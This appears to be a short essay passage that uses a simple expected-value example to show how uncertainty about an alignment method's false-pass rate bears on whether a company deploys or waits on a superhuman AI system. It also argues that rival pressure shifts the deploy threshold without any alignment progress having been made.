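*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that the evidence will still be ambiguous when people have to decide whether to gamble on deploying a superhuman system or block it. They can make that decision sensibly without knowing the false-pass rate.

Suppose deploying a system gains 1 unit if its alignment method holds and loses 9 if the method fails, while waiting gains 0. The company should deploy only if the method has more than a 90% chance of holding. Both estimates from the earlier example, 37% and 80%, are below that, so the company should wait whichever is right. If a failure lost only 1 unit, the threshold would be 50%, and the decision would depend on the false-pass rate.

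Waiting also does harm if a less careful company is about to deploy its own system. If that harm is 3 units, and a failure again does 9 units of harm, the threshold falls from 90% to 60%. An estimate of 80% now exceeds the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about alignment.

A decision to deploy can't measure progress, since a rival's plans can change it. A rise in the estimated chance that a method works isn't a reliable measure either. When the method passes a test and the estimate goes from 30% to 80%, people have become more confident in the method, but it is no better than it was the day before.

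A good decision also doesn't show how good the test was. If the company waits, nobody finds out whether the method would have failed, so the false-pass rate is still unknown when the next decision comes.
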